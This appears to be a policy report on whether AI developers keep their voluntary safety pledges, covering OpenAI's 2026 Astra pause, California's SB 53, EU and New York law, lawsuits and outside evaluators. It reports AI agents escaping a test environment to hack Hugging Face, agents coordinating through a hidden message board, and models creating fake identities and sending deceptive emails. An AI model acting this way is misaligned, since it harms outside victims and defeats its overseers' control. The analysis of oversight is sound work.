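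Defense officials had a more cynical explanation, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). They believed Amodei was trying to impress his own employees and engineers at rival companies. The refusal did have some benefits. Barbara Booth reported that Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on 28 February. But if Amodei meant the refusal as a signal, it was a costly one, which makes it more believable.

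This case differs from the others because the limits were contract terms, and the customer bound by them was asking to remove them. Anthropic could have agreed without breaching the contract. In the same week, it dropped its pledge to pause, which it had also been free to change. Anthropic was penalized for keeping its promise, not for breaking it, as in the signing game, and the penalty came from the government, which would normally be expected to hold companies to their safety promises.

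### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of any model with Critical capabilities until it had worked out adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI came close to this threshold in August 2026 with an unreleased model called Astra. The company's own posts give a more complicated order of events than some news reports, which described a single pause after a Critical rating.

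| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra and paused work on it that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
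| 1 September | Formally rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI paused a large training run for two weeks while it suspected that Astra was Critical, and restarted it four days before making the rating official. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety.

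OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for the new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the work being monitored, and mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company explained in general terms that its safeguards had to stay ahead of its models.

OpenAI was less consistent about what had prompted the new safeguards. It told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* quoted its head of research, Mia Glaese, as saying that everything it was doing was meant to prevent another such incident. The cause matters for judging the pledge because, if OpenAI would have paused after an embarrassing break-in anyway, the framework had little effect even though OpenAI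 complied with it. The 7 August restrictions are easier to attribute to the framework, because OpenAI announced them as a response to its threshold and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required them.

OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would leave without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Freedman still considered the effort legitimate, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a good sign.

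The strongest reason for doubt is that OpenAI decided for itself when it had met the promise. It released Astra 27 days after its first warning, while it was still planning to revise the framework. Its evidence included tests in which an earlier model had tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time and Astra never tried. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say, sensibly, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, but this caveat would have been more useful before the release.

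Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. By 2 September it too had paused some training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI's restraint may have made it easier for Anthropic to hold back. But Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, so both companies may simply have been reacting to similar incidents.

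### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 led to part of this pause. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services.

It is hard to find a pledge that this incident clearly broke. Most pledges concern what a company does before it releases a model, and this happened during internal testing. Under the Seoul text, signers should assess risks before and during training, but only "as appropriate". OpenAI's rule for Critical models did not apply, because no model had that rating before Astra, which was not involved. The White House commitments of 2023 covered cyber risks, but companies were only supposed to test for them, which OpenAI was doing. The most relevant pledge came afterwards, in the White House Accord of September 2026, which says that developers should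 make sure their models do not break into other systems.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It later said that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI watched its customers' agents more carefully than some of its own. Part of that gap is hard to avoid, because testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, but they can still isolate and monitor the model. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

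OpenAI's staff could hardly have warned about the message board where the agents had been leaving one another notes for months, because employees did not know about it. No public account appears to describe an employee who foresaw this particular failure, but staff had given more general warnings. When Leike resigned in 2024, he wrote that OpenAI should put much more of its effort into security, monitoring and safety, and that he doubted it was on course to get these right. The same year, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party for another model, GPT-4o, before knowing whether the model was safe.

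Leike warned about the right subject, but the promised 20% of computing power might not have prevented the break-in. The Superalignment team worked on controlling future systems, while better logs and stricter isolation might have been enough to stop this incident. California has since sued OpenAI over it, and the case may show whether a court can find a duty that the pledges left out.

### Cost, vagueness and visibility

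A promise might be more likely to fail when it is costly to keep, when it is vague, or when outsiders cannot easily see a breach. The table compares these explanations. It omits the break-in because no promise clearly applied to it.

| Promise | Costly to keep? | Clear what was due, and when? | Could outsiders easily see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power | Yes | No | No | Apparently broken |
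| Google: report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably not | No | Yes | Disputed, 22 days after release |
| xAI: final framework | No | Yes | Yes | Broken, 102 days late |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| Anthropic: military limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| OpenAI: halt at the Critical level | Yes | Yes | No | Kept, by its own account |

The kept and broken promises differ most in how clear they were. If Google's late card counts as a failure, companies kept three of the four clear promises and neither of the two vague ones. The promises differ less in how visible a breach would have been, since companies kept one of the three whose breach would have been easy to see and two of the other three.

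Companies kept three of the four promises that were hard to keep but neither of the two easy ones. This appears to be the opposite of what we would expect, probably because of how the cases were chosen. A company that keeps an easy promise, such as publishing a document on time, attracts no attention, so the easy promises that become news are mostly broken ones.

The result for vagueness is also fragile. Many weak efforts under vague promises will never count as breaches. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that even a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws but excludes many flaws in the models "arguably complies" with the White House commitments. The sample is also very small, at six cases. If the three columns had been filled in by coin toss, there would be about a 29% chance that at least one column would match five or more of the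 six results in the expected direction, as vagueness does.

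## Laws and outside evaluators that check AI pledges

In 2025, xAI missed its own deadline for a final safety framework, and no regulator could fine it for being late. States that break human rights treaties may at least have to answer to their own judges, local campaigners and a committee that questions their delegates. Until 2026, AI developers faced few such checks. California has since made it unlawful for the largest developers to ignore their own safety frameworks, and state officials and campaigners have begun to use older consumer law against companies' safety claims. Outside evaluators also examine the models, but they nearly always depend on the developer for access.

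### How SB 53 turns a framework into a duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Signers at Seoul had already promised to publish one, but a company that doesn't follow its framework now breaks state law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

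The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of models used only inside the company. California doesn't set the thresholds itself. California's law is aimed at catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

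Some duties apply whatever the developer's framework contains. A large developer must publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or how well it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

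Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But few incidents qualify. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. If nobody is, the closest category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report under this law. The public will learn little from the reports, because they are exempt from public records requests and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

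The whistleblower terms protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, and who may be the only witnesses to a skipped safety test. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

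### What the law would have caught

Under SB 53, a large developer that lacks a compliant framework, as xAI did for months in 2025, now risks a fine. The law also requires a report on a new model no later than its release, a deadline that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have missed. Google's defence that the release was experimental might still help, because the law doesn't count a model as deployed if outsiders receive it mainly to help develop or evaluate it. A company could try to stretch that exception to cover a public trial.

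OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power would be harder to enforce because it appeared in an announcement, so breaking it would not breach a framework. The attorney general would have to show that the promise was a misleading statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could reply that it intended to keep the promise when it made it.

A company can also rewrite the framework that SB 53 holds it to. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, and nobody has to approve either. Read literally, the law lets a developer relax a rule, release a model the next day and tell the public a month later. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and published its reasons, as the law requires.

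SB 53 also gives companies a mild reason to make vaguer promises. Suppose one developer promises ten specific tests by fixed dates, another promises "appropriate" testing, and each runs only half of the tests it should. The first has committed five violations and could owe up to $5 million. The attorney general would struggle to prove even one violation by the second. Although the law makes clear promises more credible, this incentive is a problem if vagueness was already the main weakness of the pledges.

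### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was not yet in force in early December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law closely follows California's but adds to the rules on incidents, company ownership and oversight. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

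A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That power could matter more than the fines, because the office may be able to make some of the duties more precise over time, while California's attorney general must mostly enforce what companies wrote.

The European Union treats a company's safety framework as a way of meeting a legal duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks that the models pose. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies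 that sign that chapter must write a framework, give it to the EU's AI Office, and generally have independent outsiders evaluate their models. They may revise the framework, but they must send the new version to the office, and the revision doesn't change their duty under the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, power to fine since August 2026 |
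| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

The penalties differ greatly for a large company. Suppose a developer with worldwide revenue of $10 billion would gain $20 million by releasing a model a week early, and thinks it has a 10% chance of paying the maximum fine. The expected fine for one violation is $100,000 in California and $30 million in the EU, so only the EU fine would be large enough to make the developer wait. We can't tell from the maximum fines how often they will be imposed. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

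Congress or a court could also override American state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

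### The first lawsuits

States have so far challenged OpenAI's safety claims mainly under older laws. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued the company and Sam Altman over ChatGPT's risks to the public. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation among the claims. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that by mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they say its chatbot does to users.

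On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, in a case about how the company develops and tests its models. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The title page does not cite SB 53, although plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law to pursue breaches of other laws.

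Bonta's argument comes close to making safety promises enforceable. OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading, that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, and that in the weeks before the attack it missed signs that agents had already escaped. If he wins, a company could face penalties for its general statements about safety, even on matters its framework doesn't cover.

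Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total could far exceed SB 53's $1 million, because California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each customer a company deceived. If a judge counted this way and found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 people, the maximum would be $250 million per defendant. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and the court to order changes to its practices.

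OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards, Boone reported. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Anyone relying on public disclosures, as the scorecards mostly do, would have missed about two-thirds of them. The state says in its complaint that even under subpoena, OpenAI had handed over "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

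On 29 September, before California sued over the break-in, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without permission. LASST sued on its own behalf and is not seeking damages, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, although Duball called the suit a class action. LASST argues that OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking law by turning off safeguards and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended. A separate California law stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI acted on its own. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

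LASST may have trouble showing that it was harmed. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and Hugging Face, the obvious victim, is not part of the case. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. In Powell and Staton's model, treaty enforcement also begins with a victim who finds it worthwhile to sue, but victims of broken AI pledges are often hard to identify. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hoped a court order would change how the whole industry develops its models (*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

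Whitmer is also one of the lawyers in a broader case from November, in which four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings against them. It cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning in a filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the plaintiffs succeed with this evidence, executives will have a reason to speak less openly about risk, even though the pledges ask for candour about it.

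### Safety statements as statements to investors

Investors can sue too. A company that sells shares to the American public is liable for material false statements in its registration documents, even if it believed them. For most later statements, investors must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Investors have long been able to bring such claims against Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, and they have been able to sue Anthropic since its shares began trading in November 2026.

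Shareholders have sued over a company's safety statements before. The mining company Massey Energy told investors that safety was a priority, and in 2010 an explosion at one of its mines in West Virginia killed 29 people. A federal judge let the shareholders' lawsuit over those statements proceed, and it settled for $265 million. But in 2019 a federal appeals court threw out a claim against the insurer Cigna because its statements about ethics and compliance were too general for investors to rely on. A safety framework that promises a particular test before release seems easier for investors to rely on than a statement that safety comes first.

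A company can reduce this exposure by warning investors in advance. Duball notes that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of the real-world harm that its agents' errors might cause. Securities law is also an odd way to protect the public, since it compensates people who lost money on shares. Shareholders would lose no money from a broken promise that raised profits and never came to light.

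### Who gets to inspect the models

The UN's torture inspectors have a right to visit prisons in some states, but no outside evaluator in the United States or Britain has a comparable right to enter an AI company.

METR, the nonprofit that also keeps the list of safety frameworks, depends on what developers agree to show it. For its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, it received confidential information about how OpenAI had trained the model, which let it check more than it could have by only testing the model's abilities. In exchange, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could at least take it into account. In August 2026, METR published a brief investigation of how the agents in the Hugging Face attack had reasoned and worked together, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's records. Johnson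 reported that METR has also told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, but it too tests models by agreement. It can get extensive access. For cybersecurity tests in July 2026, it had two leading models with key safeguards switched off and deliberately connected them to the internet. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute published these results although they embarrassed both it and the developers, which is some evidence of its independence.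 The results also show that evaluators need their own safeguards.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with five developers that allow testing before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated agreements from 2024. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But OpenAI wanted those flaws fixed. A developer may be less willing to act on a finding that would delay a valuable model, and CAISI's agreements do not appear to let it stop a release.

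In August 2026 White House officials and leading developers agreed on another voluntary review, under which a company may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The government did not publish the framework. Nolan reported that companies are asked to submit models as close to launch as possible, and that the framework seems to exclude models whose weights anyone can download. Access during the review is tightly controlled, and the company's own employees may face limits on using the model. If so, the review could reduce the risks of internal use, but only in the last weeks before release. Most pledges neglect those risks, though the Hugging Face agents were running on a model still in testing.

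Critics mainly object to the framework's secrecy. Some secrecy may be justified, because a published test for hacking ability could show attackers what to aim for. But outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or what happens when one does badly. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation argued, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." From the other side of the debate, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objected that the government was creating a licensing regime behind closed doors.

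The White House Accord of September 2026 relies on auditors that the companies hire. As of early December, no audit under it appears to be public, but the companies' deadline for hiring the auditors has not yet passed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

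The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how that communication was handled. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

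The two accounts overlap. OpenAI may sincerely have objected to how Korbak shared information, and colleagues could still tell METR less as a result. A company needs some confidentiality rules, or it would hesitate to let evaluators in at all. Without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary rule or punished people for helping an evaluator.

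SB 53 might not have protected them in either case. The people to whom it lets employees safely report include the attorney general and federal authorities, but not METR or any other private evaluator. An employee who discovers a broken pledge is therefore better protected when going to a prosecutor than when answering questions from an evaluator the company invited in. Staff warnings can be valuable. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack.

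### Whether to make the checks compulsory

The best argument for voluntary pledges is that they can be made quickly. The White House Accord came out of a single meeting. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but companies will not have to obey it until January 2027. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 and could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Over that time, the technology and ideas about how to test it changed greatly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that an earlier congressional report on AI had been "rendered obsolete".

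Pledges also let companies try out rules before anyone has to obey them, and lawmakers can then copy what works. The resulting laws may turn out to be the pledges' main achievement. If California had written Anthropic's 2023 framework into law, it would have locked in a three-month testing interval that Anthropic soon found too short. The California Legislature later found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as good practice, and it made them compulsory because not every developer's reporting was good enough.

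But this only justifies pledges as a first step. Companies have been writing frameworks for three years, and some that signed at Seoul still have none. A voluntary scheme also does not constrain developers that stay out, and the others still fear losing ground to them. A law that penalises every company for rushing can remove that fear. SB 53 reduces it only slightly, because it holds each company to its own framework, and a rival's framework may require less.

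Several developers now support compulsory outside checks. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their work (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). In September Amodei proposed giving such evaluators "employee-like access" so they could check whether a company keeps its commitments. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry standards body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers, and Elon Musk wanted rivals to test one another's models.

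Giving outside testers access would not be enough on its own. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find. The chemical industry's compulsory audits apparently changed little, which supports her point.

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from November 2026, Amodei proposes rules that would bind both Anthropic and its rivals and go further than any American law in force. They would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

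David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would use the rules to protect its position. The concern is reasonable, since a company with thousands of employees can handle inspections more easily than a new one can. A revenue threshold like the $500 million in SB 53 would exempt small developers, but not a fast-growing one that has just passed it. The larger obstacle is that Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, as Duball reported when the companies signed the Accord.
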